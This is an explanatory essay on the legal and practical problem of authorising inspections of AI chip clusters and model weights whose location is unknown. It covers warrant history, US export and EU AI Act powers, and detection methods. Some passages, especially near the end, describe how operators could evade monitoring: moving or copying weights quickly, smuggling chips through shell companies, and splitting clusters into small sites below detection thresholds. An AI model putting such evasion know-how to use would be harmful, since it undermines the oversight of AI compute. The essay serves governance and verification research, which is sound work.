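# Authorising inspections of AI compute and model weights when their location is unknown

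## Why an unknown location makes an inspection hard to authorise

To inspect AI compute or model weights, officials visit a place where someone keeps AI chips, or the files that make up a trained AI model, and check whether the holder is following a rule. If the holder refuses to let them in, they need legal permission to enter. English law since the 1760s, and American law after it, have generally required that permission to specify where the officials may go. A regulator with excellent evidence that a hidden set of chips exists can therefore be unable to apply for an ordinary search warrant, because it has no address to put on the application.

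### What the inspectors would check

A data centre is a building that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to racks, the tall metal frames that hold computer servers. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one task, such as training a model. The company that runs the building does not necessarily own the computers in it. Many data centres have tenants, who install their own equipment or rent computing time on someone else's.

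US export rules measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a little under 16,000 TPP, so about 750 of them have a combined 12 million TPP. Servers usually hold eight H100s each, so a cluster of 750 would need fewer than a hundred servers, which might take up one room of a large data centre.

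Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and operators store them as ordinary files. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with access to the files can make an exact, working copy.

Inspectors would count the chips and compare the total with what the operator has declared. They might also want to know what the chips are doing, and whether the operator has a copy of a model that the rules forbid it to have. The logs of the jobs the chips ran may be on a machine in a different building from the chips, and a copy of the weights may be on any drive large enough to hold it.

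### Four kinds of unknown location

In the mildest case, the regulator knows the building but not the rack. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a domestic version of this problem in *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987). Baltimore police had a warrant to search a man's third-floor apartment, but the floor contained two apartments, and they found contraband in the neighbour's before they realised this. The Court upheld the search, largely because the officers had reasonably believed there was only one apartment. Officials inspecting a shared data centre could not count on the same excuse, because they would know in advance that it has many tenants.

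Sometimes the regulator knows the operator but not the building. Sales records might show that a company bought several hundred H100s, while the company rents space in dozens of data centres. Evidence against the company is not evidence about any one of those data centres. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that a US search warrant requires a fair probability that evidence is in the place to be searched, which may well belong to someone innocent. Certainty about the offender is therefore not enough on its own to authorise a search of a particular building.

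The regulator may also know neither who has the chips nor where they are. It might, for example, learn from a distributor's books that a batch has gone missing. US police are in a similar position when they know where and when a crime took place but have no suspect. They sometimes use a reverse warrant, which requires a company to search its records for anyone who fits criteria such as an area and a time. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining phone-location data this way is a search, but left open whether a warrant is enough to make it lawful (Congressional Research Service, *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026).

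In any of these cases, the chips or weights may also be moved. Moving a cluster takes trucks and probably days, but copying two terabytes of weights over a fast connection (10 gigabits per second) takes about half an hour, so the weights could leave a building after the judge signs and before the inspectors arrive. Copying is also worse for the regulator than moving, because a seizure at one address leaves the other copy in use.

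In American law, information is stale when it is too old to support a belief that evidence is still at a particular place. A Congressional Research Service note (2026) that covers staleness also describes a case in which an agent had given no specific reason to think that illegal images would be in a vehicle. The court upheld the warrant anyway, because the agent knew from experience that people often enough keep such material on portable devices in several places. A regulator could make the same argument about model weights. But investigators in that case had already identified premises, and the agent's experience only justified extending the search beyond them.

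### The warrant clause and what produced it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Its warrant clause provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause ...". Probable cause is the factual showing that a judge must have before issuing a warrant. Lawyers call the requirement to describe the place and the persons or things "particularity".

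The particularity requirement limits a search to the areas and things for which there is probable cause, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Garrison*. It also requires the judge to decide in advance what the officers may look for and where, rather than leaving those choices to the officers during the search.

Under the Fourth Amendment, a warrant must describe the things to be seized as well as the place to be searched. In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), officers had the exact address of a house in San Antonio and a warrant for books, records and other written material concerning the Communist Party of Texas. They searched for more than four hours and took about 2,000 items in 14 cartons, including the owner's marriage certificate, but found none of the party's own records. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a general warrant, which leaves officers to decide whom, where or what to search.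 The Court was at its strictest because the things were books, and it declined to say whether such a loose description would have been enough for weapons or whiskey. A regulator looking for a cluster has the opposite problem, because it can describe an H100 precisely, and perhaps the contents of a weights file, but not the place to be searched.

The people who wrote the clause had recent abuses in mind, including the writ of assistance, a court document that let customs officers search for smuggled goods. An English statute from the reign of Charles II allowed the writ's holder to go by day into "any house, Shop, Cellar, Warehouse, room, or any other place", and to break open doors if anyone resisted. John Adams's *Abstract of the Argument* records both sides of a hearing in Boston in February 1761 on whether the local court could issue such writs. Jeremiah Gridley, for the customs officers,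 relied on the statute and on necessity. He argued that the revenue paid for fleets and armies, and that collecting it mattered more than any individual's liberty. A regulator with a dangerous model to find and a long list of buildings to search will be tempted by the same argument.

James Otis, for the inhabitants of Boston, objected that the writ had no end date, that officers never had to report back to the court, and that they could pass it to one another. He described a customs officer named Ware who, when a justice called him in for breaking the Sabbath or swearing, responded by searching the justice's house from top to bottom. But Otis accepted "special" writs for named houses, on the oath of someone who suspected that the goods were there. He lost, and *Thomas Hutchinson's Draft of a Writ of Assistance*, from December of that year, opens by addressing every officer and subject in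 the province.

In England the targets were writers, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Stanford*. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered four royal messengers to find whoever had written, printed and published issue 45 of *The North Briton*, and to seize them with their papers. John Wilkes, who had published it, sued and won damages. Halifax's warrant against John Entick, another opposition writer, did name him but gave no address. It ordered the messengers to bring him in with his books and papers, and they searched his house for four hours. Lord Camden held the search unlawful in *Entick v. Carrington*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1765.

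The legal scholar Timothy Endicott points out in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* that the warrant named Entick, and that it was unlawful because a secretary of state had no power to order the search of a house on suspicion of seditious libel. Popular accounts often treat the case instead as another defeat for general warrants. The outcome is not in doubt, but Camden's exact words should be quoted with some caution. The famous version did not appear until 1781, and Lincoln's Inn notes that two manuscript reports from nearer the time lack his best-known lines.

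In the 1781 version, the messengers' lawyers compared Halifax's warrant to the old warrant for stolen goods, and Camden answered that the law put strict conditions on that search. The owner had to swear that the goods were "lodged in such place", attend the search, and face liability as a trespasser if they were not there. Eighteenth-century lawyers therefore accepted a search for a movable object, but only if someone would swear to its location. A regulator who knows that chips exist, but not where, is like an owner who knows only that the goods are gone and so cannot swear to where they are.

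According to the Heritage Foundation's *Warrant Clause*, historians generally agree that the clause adopted the decisions in favour of Wilkes and Entick and the argument Otis had made and lost. In Britain, according to an editor's note to the Court of Common Pleas judgment, the House of Commons declared general warrants illegal in April 1766 except where an act of Parliament provided for them. That exception left Parliament free to allow broader searches, but Congress cannot do the same because the Warrant Clause binds it too.

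There is disagreement over how far this history should govern modern searches. The Institute for Justice, a US law firm that campaigns for property rights, argued in its brief in *Chatrie* that a warrant is a general warrant if officers and a company settle its targets while carrying it out. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* calls analysis through an eighteenth-century lens "almost comically anachronistic". It points to warrants that describe an unknown suspect only by a DNA profile, and concludes that search criteria can be particular enough if they are likely to catch only probable offenders. This is a fair answer for people and phone records, but it works less well for a cluster. "The building that holds 750 undeclared H100s" may well describe exactly one building, but officials often won't be able to tell which one without going inside.

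### Power, authorisation and conduct

Arguments about inspections often fail to distinguish between a statute that creates a power to inspect, an authorisation for one inspection, and the conduct of that inspection. The old cases are useful here because the errors in them occurred at different stages.

Entick won because no statute or common-law rule gave a secretary of state the power to order the search, so it made no difference how clearly the warrant named him. The Boston customs officers did have a statutory power to search, at least on Gridley's reading. Otis objected that they lacked proper authorisation, meaning a magistrate's decision, on sworn grounds, to allow the search of a particular house.

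Whether officers carried out a warrant reasonably is a separate issue from whether the warrant was valid, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the two separately in *Garrison*. In *Entick*, Halifax had told the messengers to take a constable and to bring the papers to him, but they took no constable and gave the papers to his law clerk. Camden held that, because of these lapses, a statute shielding officers who obeyed their warrants would not have protected the messengers even if it had covered them.

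An agency that has no legal power to search cannot make up for it by searching carefully. Camden considered whether safeguards such as a witness and an inventory could make the seizure of papers lawful, and replied that for judges to add them would be "not judgment, but legislation". The same reasoning would apply to an agency that promised to look only at chip serial numbers, if no law authorised it to enter.

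An unknown location causes the most problems at the authorisation stage. Without knowing any addresses, a legislature can create a power to inspect any premises where someone keeps regulated chips. States can also agree to allow challenge inspections, in which one state asks for access to a suspected site in another, whether or not anyone has declared the site. But an official who wants to use one of these powers must specify the location or find a form of authorisation that does not depend on an address.

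### An invented case

In this invented example, a rule requires operators to declare any cluster above 12 million TPP. The regulator has evidence that one operator holds about 750 undeclared H100-class chips, together with a forbidden copy of a one-trillion-parameter model, in one of 40 candidate buildings. That many chips is right at the threshold, so inspectors would have to count them to be sure that the operator should have declared the cluster. The copy of the model is a breach regardless of the number of chips.

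The regulator knows who operates the cluster but not which of the 40 buildings it is in, or which rack if that building is a shared data centre. Its evidence about the operator may be very strong, but its evidence about any one building is weak. If nothing favours one building over another, each has a 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) chance of holding the cluster. A judge who authorised inspections of all 40 would almost certainly be letting inspectors into the right building, but also into 39 where the cluster is not. Meanwhile, the operator can copy the model to another of the 40 buildings or to a portable drive in about half an hour.

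## Which laws give a power to inspect compute or weights

In the invented case, operators must declare any cluster above 12 million TPP. This rule has no real counterpart in US federal law or the EU's AI Act. The United States came close in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to require anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

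To authorise an inspection, officials need a law that imposes a duty on the holder of the compute or weights and a law that lets them check compliance. Existing laws tend to provide one without the other. US export law allows searches, but its duties concern exports. California has imposed duties on the developers of the largest models without giving anyone a right to enter their buildings.

| Law | Who may check | What they may check | Trigger | Physical entry? | Must the site be named? |
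|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (US) | Commerce Department | Controlled items, vehicles carrying them, business records | Enforcing export rules | Yes, within constitutional limits | Not by the statute |
| End-use checks abroad | US export officials | Exported items and their use | A licence application or past shipment | Only with consent | In practice, yes |
| Defense Production Act (US) | President or a delegate | Records, premises, property | Administering or enforcing the Act | Yes, within constitutional limits | Not by the statute |
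| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | State agencies | Developers' reports | Set deadlines and safety incidents | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 (EU) | European Commission | Documents, and the model itself | Doubts about compliance or serious risk | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 74, with Regulation 2019/1020 (EU) | Mainly national authorities | AI systems, records, business premises | A complaint or the authority's own initiative | Yes, including unannounced | Not by the Regulation |

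### Searches under US federal law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), it may demand books and records, issue subpoenas, and inspect, search or seize controlled items. It may also search vehicles it believes are carrying illegal exports, and its agents can execute warrants and make arrests. A subpoena goes to a person or company, so BIS can use one to ask an operator where its chips are.

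BIS has these powers to enforce export law, which limits their use against a hidden cluster in the United States. The export regulations cover nearly every item in the country, including an H100 in a Virginia data centre, but the owner can install and run that H100 without telling anyone and still comply with the regulations. To use its powers, BIS would need some reason to suspect an export violation, such as false paperwork or a plan to ship chips abroad without a licence.

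The Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden order relied on, has a broader inspection clause. Section 705 lets the president require reports and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" when needed to administer or enforce the Act. The government must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no agency already has adequate data. A president could use the section to bring back cluster reporting and send inspectors to check the reports. However, Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so anyone relying on section 705 would first have to confirm that it is still in force.

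### End-use checks abroad

BIS also checks on chips after they leave the country. ECRA authorises visits to a foreign buyer both before BIS grants a licence and after delivery, when the visit is to see whether the goods are where they should be and what the buyer is using them for. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carry out many of these end-use checks.

An American statute can't give an American official the right to enter a building in Malaysia. The host government must agree, and in practice so must the company. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend them.

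If a government or company refuses, BIS can make future trade harder. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose reliability it could not confirm, and exporters face extra requirements when dealing with them. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS begins the process of adding a company to this list if the company's government has prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which has much tighter licence requirements. Governments also have their own reason to cooperate, because BIS considers how well each country works with it on enforcement when reviewing licence applications for chips going to certain countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

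These checks start from the address on a licence application or a shipping record. If officers arrive and the chips are missing, they have good evidence against the buyer but may be no closer to finding the chips. Inspecting chips is easier before export, when their location is known. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test certain chips before they are exported to China.

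### The November 2026 export rule

For several years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using "data centers in third countries" to get around existing restrictions.

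The rule added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The section requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

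National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. But the rule counts only the computing power available to restricted companies, which may be much less than the total in the building. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could be below the threshold if fewer than 758 of them were available to those companies. Inspectors who counted every chip would still need the customer records to establish a breach.

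Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting their capacity between sites. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", separate sites networked to work as a single pool. Forty linked sites with 19 H100s each would count as 760 chips. Inspecting one building couldn't prove such a breach, and the best evidence might be in the software that divides work between the sites.

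BIS mostly relies on chip sellers to find out who uses the computing power. A seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers, and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. An uncooperative data centre may therefore find it hard to buy more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that wants to grow but matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

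The rule also requires operators of foreign data centres to get BIS's authorisation if they start providing restricted companies with more computing power than it allows, even though the chips have not moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

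The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of what it shipped, how many and to whom. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Records like these show where chips were delivered, though the owner may have moved them since. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require chips to help verify their own location. SIA (2026), the US chip industry's trade association, opposes it.

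A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the new requirements as licensing, reporting and due diligence, none of which gives BIS a right of entry. To inspect a foreign data centre, BIS would still need consent to an end-use check. Data centres in the United States are outside the rule because the chips in them are not exports.

The rule also removed the export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, had created ECCN 4E091 to cover the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework, so the removal changed little in practice. But an official who suspects that someone has sent such weights abroad can no longer cite 4E091 as the control that was violated.

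### The dispute over BIS's authority

It is unclear whether Congress has given BIS the power to issue all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that it did not already have that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law.

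BIS maintains that it is still regulating chips. The EAR treat a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can require a licence just as an export can. On this view, a data centre that starts serving restricted companies has transferred its chips to a new use, and the rule's preamble calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The argument is strongest for new shipments, which nobody doubts BIS can regulate, and weaker for an operator that imported nothing itself and has only taken on a new customer.

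The dispute could affect inspections as well as licences, because an operator that received a subpoena could argue that it had no duty for BIS to investigate. It might not be able to settle the point in advance, because ECRA exempts BIS's actions from the statute under which people usually challenge federal regulations. Some in Congress strongly support the rule, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and called it "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). A court would still have to decide whether ECRA as written allows the rule.

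### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives state officials no right to enter a data centre. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

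Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on what developers report and on penalties for failing to report. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services.

Some state proposals go further and require independent audits. What an auditor may do under Illinois's SB 315 or any later bill depends on the bill's exact wording. An auditor hired by the developer can visit the sites covered by their contract, but this does not give a state official permission to enter those sites, let alone a site the developer has kept out of the contract.

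These laws also do not cover everyone whom inspectors might need to search. For example, a company that has stolen a copy of a frontier model but has never trained a large model itself may not be a frontier developer under SB 53.

### The European Union's two sets of powers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and for AI systems, which are the products people build with them. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2026.

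Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester send requests to the model over a network, or through other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to fix problems, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

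The AI Office can use these powers without knowing where the model is. A tester in Brussels can query a model over an API even if its weights are in Finland or Texas. But the provider decides which copy to connect, so the test cannot show whether another copy exists. Articles 91 to 93 also do not authorise anyone to enter a building, although the Commission's inspectors can enter business premises in competition cases.

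For AI systems, Article 74 of the AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking that products are safe and lawful, and extends it to the companies that provide or deploy those systems. Article 14 of the regulation requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections, and to enter "any premises, land or means of transport" that a company uses for its business in order to find violations and obtain evidence. Each member state decides whether its authority can use these powers on its own or must first apply to a court.

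This is the closest current law comes to the power a regulator would want when looking for a hidden cluster. It covers any premises the company uses for its business, so the regulation itself doesn't require the authority to have a particular address. Those premises arguably include rack space the company rents in someone else's data centre. The AI Office can sometimes use the same power, because Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model.

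Anyone planning to use these powers needs the text as amended in 2026 by the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The Commission's original proposal included changes to Article 75. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the final law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those dates, authorities have fewer duties to enforce by entering a company's premises.

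The more basic difficulty is that authorities can enter only to check for violations of existing rules. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the criterion for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It doesn't require anyone to declare how many chips they have, so a company with 750 H100s in a basement in Rotterdam doesn't violate the Act merely by not disclosing them.

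### Access by agreement

Companies can let inspectors in without a statute requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable, so a company that turned its auditor away would not be breaking the law.

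Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company may well see things that a visiting inspector would miss, such as a training job that uses more chips than the company has disclosed. They might be how a regulator first learns of a hidden cluster. But their access depends on the company's permission, and a company that is hiding a cluster is unlikely to let them see it.

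A licensing scheme can require applicants to grant access. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit companies that applied. BIS has tried something similar for data centres. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up a scheme under which approved foreign data centres could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to send BIS regular reports and accept on-site inspections, according to the trade publication Capacity. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme, but BIS's general programme for approved buyers remains and also relies on their agreeing to on-site reviews.

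Licence conditions are a good way to inspect sites that operators have declared. They do not cover the hidden site of an operator that never applied for a licence, because that operator has not agreed to them. A licensing law could still help if it made running a large cluster without a licence an offence. Investigators could then cite that offence when applying for a search warrant, although they would still need an address.

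### The invented case

Whether any of these powers applies to the invented case depends on which country the 40 buildings are in. In the United States, BIS could subpoena the operator or search for the chips only if it suspected an export violation, and failing to declare a cluster is not one. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could support an inspection, but the president would first have to issue an order or regulation applying it to AI clusters.

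If the buildings are in Malaysia, the November rule applies only if the operator provides computing power to restricted companies. Even then, 750 H100s total about 11.9 million TPP, so the operator would be eight chips short of a breach. BIS could ask for an end-use check, but Malaysia could refuse, and BIS would need to say which of the 40 buildings it wanted to visit.

In the EU, a market surveillance authority could enter premises that the operator uses for its business, but only to check whether an AI system complies with the AI Act or another product law. The AI Office could demand access to the forbidden model if the operator were the model's provider and had put it on the EU market. An operator that secretly keeps a copy for internal use might well meet neither condition.

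None of these laws would let the regulator enforce the invented rule as it stands, so the legislature would also have to create an inspection power. Suppose it lets officials enter any premises where an operator keeps AI chips or model weights, subject to whatever authorisation the constitution requires. The statute has to mention weights separately because the forbidden copy could be on a drive in an office with no AI chips.

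## Narrowing the list of places that may hold a hidden cluster

A legal power to enter any premises that hold AI chips is of little use until officials can decide which premises to enter. They can search for buildings that look like data centres, or they can trace the chips from the factory to the point where the records stop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracing the chips. Only a few companies make them, so their supply chain is easier to monitor than every building that might contain a computer room.

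Scher and Thiergart would start from a known point, such as the factory or a site where inspectors have already counted the chips, and track them from there. A regulator that learns of a hidden cluster has usually missed the chance to do this, so it has to work out where the chips are now from several weaker kinds of evidence, most of which are less useful for smaller clusters.

### How small a hidden cluster can be

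At eight chips per server, 750 H100s fill about 94 servers. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster draws roughly 1 megawatt (MW), plus cooling. With four servers to a rack, it takes up 24 racks, which would fit in a classroom-sized room.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had a capacity of about 946 MW. The 750-chip cluster is about a thousandth of that size, so the ease of finding Colossus 2 is little guide to the chances of finding a cluster that occupies a single room.

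Most research on verification concerns larger clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. This limit makes sense if the worry is that someone will secretly train a frontier model from scratch. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need many more chips, which would make the cluster easier to find.

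Running an existing model takes far less hardware than training one. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 can hold the two terabytes of a one-trillion-parameter model. One rack of 32 chips could therefore run the forbidden copy in the invented case. A regulator mainly worried about the copy may be looking for a cluster much smaller than the reporting threshold.

The table gives rough limits for each kind of evidence, based on this arithmetic.

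| Evidence | What it can show | Common false alarms | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Buyer, quantity and delivery address | Lawful resale, chips in storage, clerical errors | When fewer chips are missing than the records have errors |
| Supplier documents | Where someone installed servers, switches or cooling | Equipment for ordinary computing | When an order is too small to stand out |
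| Electricity data | A steady load and its size | Other heavy computing, cold stores, factories | Below about 1 MW in a separate building, and at much higher loads inside a large data centre |
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling units, waste heat | Any building that gives off similar heat | Often well above 1 MW |
| Open sources | Plans, staff and hardware | Projects that nobody built | When a site needs no permit and gets no publicity |
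| Whistleblowers | A particular room and who runs it | Honest mistakes and grudges | No fixed size, though fewer people know about a small site |

### Following the chips on paper

Sales records are the obvious place to start. A chip maker or server company knows how many chips it sold, to whom, and usually their serial numbers and delivery address. The regulator can subtract the chips that operators have declared. The rest are either missing or in a place nobody has reported.

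Chips are often hard to trace beyond their delivery address. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how smugglers tend to work. A shell company or distributor lawfully imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. The company may have disappeared by the time anyone asks about the chips. Grunewald says that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

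Sales records list individual chips, so they can in principle help find clusters of any size, but they contain mistakes. If a seller's records cover 100,000 chips and 1 percent of the entries are wrong or out of date, 1,000 chips will appear to be in the wrong place, which is more than the 750 in the hidden cluster. A shortfall of 750 chips is a good reason to question the buyer, but it is weak evidence that the cluster exists and no evidence of where it is.

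Other suppliers may know more about where the chips ended up. A cluster needs fast network switches, heavy power cabling and cooling, and somebody has to install them. Leases, insurance policies and installers' invoices often give the address of the room itself. Warranty claims can be even more useful, because an owner who returns a faulty chip gives its serial number and probably an address for the replacement. Any one of these documents usually has an innocent explanation, since ordinary data centres buy the same switches and cables, but several that point to the same building are persuasive.

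If the chips belong to a cloud company that rents them out, its billing records are another source. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours of use, the power draw and the network traffic. Software trained on data like this has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, the companies and customers in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. Even a 5 percent error rate would be a problem if only one customer were hiding a cluster among 1,000 lawful ones, because wrongly flagging 5 percent of the lawful customers would give the regulator 50 false leads.

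Each of these records also covers only one company's business. A data centre operator that only rents out space may know nothing about a tenant's chips except how much electricity they use.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

A cluster training a model uses a lot of power almost continuously, whereas offices and shops use less at night. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 large language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This is an average of 150 kilowatts, so the 750-chip cluster at full load would use six to seven times as much.

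An electricity company would probably notice an extra 1 MW at a small warehouse. At a 30 MW data centre, the same load would be only about 3 percent of the total and could easily be a new tenant or a hot week. Electricity data therefore helps a regulator least at shared data centres, which are the most natural place to put 24 racks.

Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, financial modelling or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms, and argues that regulators need those figures before basing decisions on it. A judge asked to authorise an inspection because a building's power use is consistent with an AI cluster will want to know how many other buildings in the city show similar use.

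Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and Ansari lists infrared imaging from a distance as a way to find undeclared data centres. This is plausible for a large site with its own cooling plant but doubtful for one room. Landsat 9, a US government satellite, measures heat in squares about 100 metres across. Spread evenly over one square, the heat from a 1 MW cluster is 100 watts per square metre, or about a tenth of strong midday sunlight, and much of it leaves the building as warm air, which the satellite hardly detects. Better sensors and night-time images would help, but they would also pick up bakeries, laundries and cold stores.

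Ordinary satellite photographs show new buildings, electrical substations, backup generators and rows of cooling units, so they are very good at revealing a data centre under construction. But a cluster that gives off 1 MW of heat needs only about as much cooling as a 10,000-square-metre office building on a hot day, so its rooftop equipment would not look unusual. If the operator rented a room in an existing data centre, the photographs might show no change. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods because the images are less robust. That seems right for large clusters, but it seems to overstate how useful the images are for finding small ones.

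### Open sources and insiders

Investigators can learn a lot from public documents. Companies apply for planning permission and grid connections, advertise for technicians who have worked with particular chips, and tell investors about their computing power. Researchers often state in their papers which hardware they used. The most common false alarm is a project that was announced but never built. Large projects are easier to find this way, since fitting out one room may not require a permit and a company hiding a cluster is unlikely to publicise it.

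A whistleblower, such as an electrician or a finance clerk, may know exactly which room holds the chips, however few there are. None of the other evidence is that specific. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, with plenty of precedent. They also suggest interviewing staff and looking for inconsistencies between their accounts, but they are unsure how well either method would work. Whether anyone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are, and perhaps only five people need to know about a 24-rack cluster.

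Informants can be wrong. A technician may not know that the company has declared the cluster, or may want revenge on an employer. But a regulator can question an informant and compare the story with delivery and power records, whereas a warm patch on an infrared image is harder to check. Someone who has seen the racks can also swear to where they are, as the owner of stolen goods had to in the eighteenth century. Intelligence agencies may have equally good information from informants or intercepted messages, but they may refuse to show it to a court.

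### Training spread over several sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every small step, so operators put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange results less often, which makes it practical to put the groups in different buildings.

Scher and Thiergart expect this to cause serious problems for any system that ignores small data centres, because several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites if the opponent is a well-resourced government.

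Splitting an already small cluster across several sites makes it much harder to detect. If it were split into ten sites with 75 H100s each, each site would need about ten servers, three racks and 100 kilowatts, roughly the power a supermarket uses. At that size, electricity data and infrared images are close to useless. Ansari notes that software that looks for training in cloud companies' records also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several companies.

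However, splitting a cluster across sites may make paper records and informants more useful. Ten sites need ten leases and ten deliveries, and more people know that something is there. The sites also have to exchange model updates. Before compression, a full set of updates is as large as the model itself, so each exchange could take half an hour even over a fast connection. A network company could see large, regular transfers between the same few buildings, even if it could not read them. Backups and video companies produce similar traffic, so this pattern would justify little more than a closer look.

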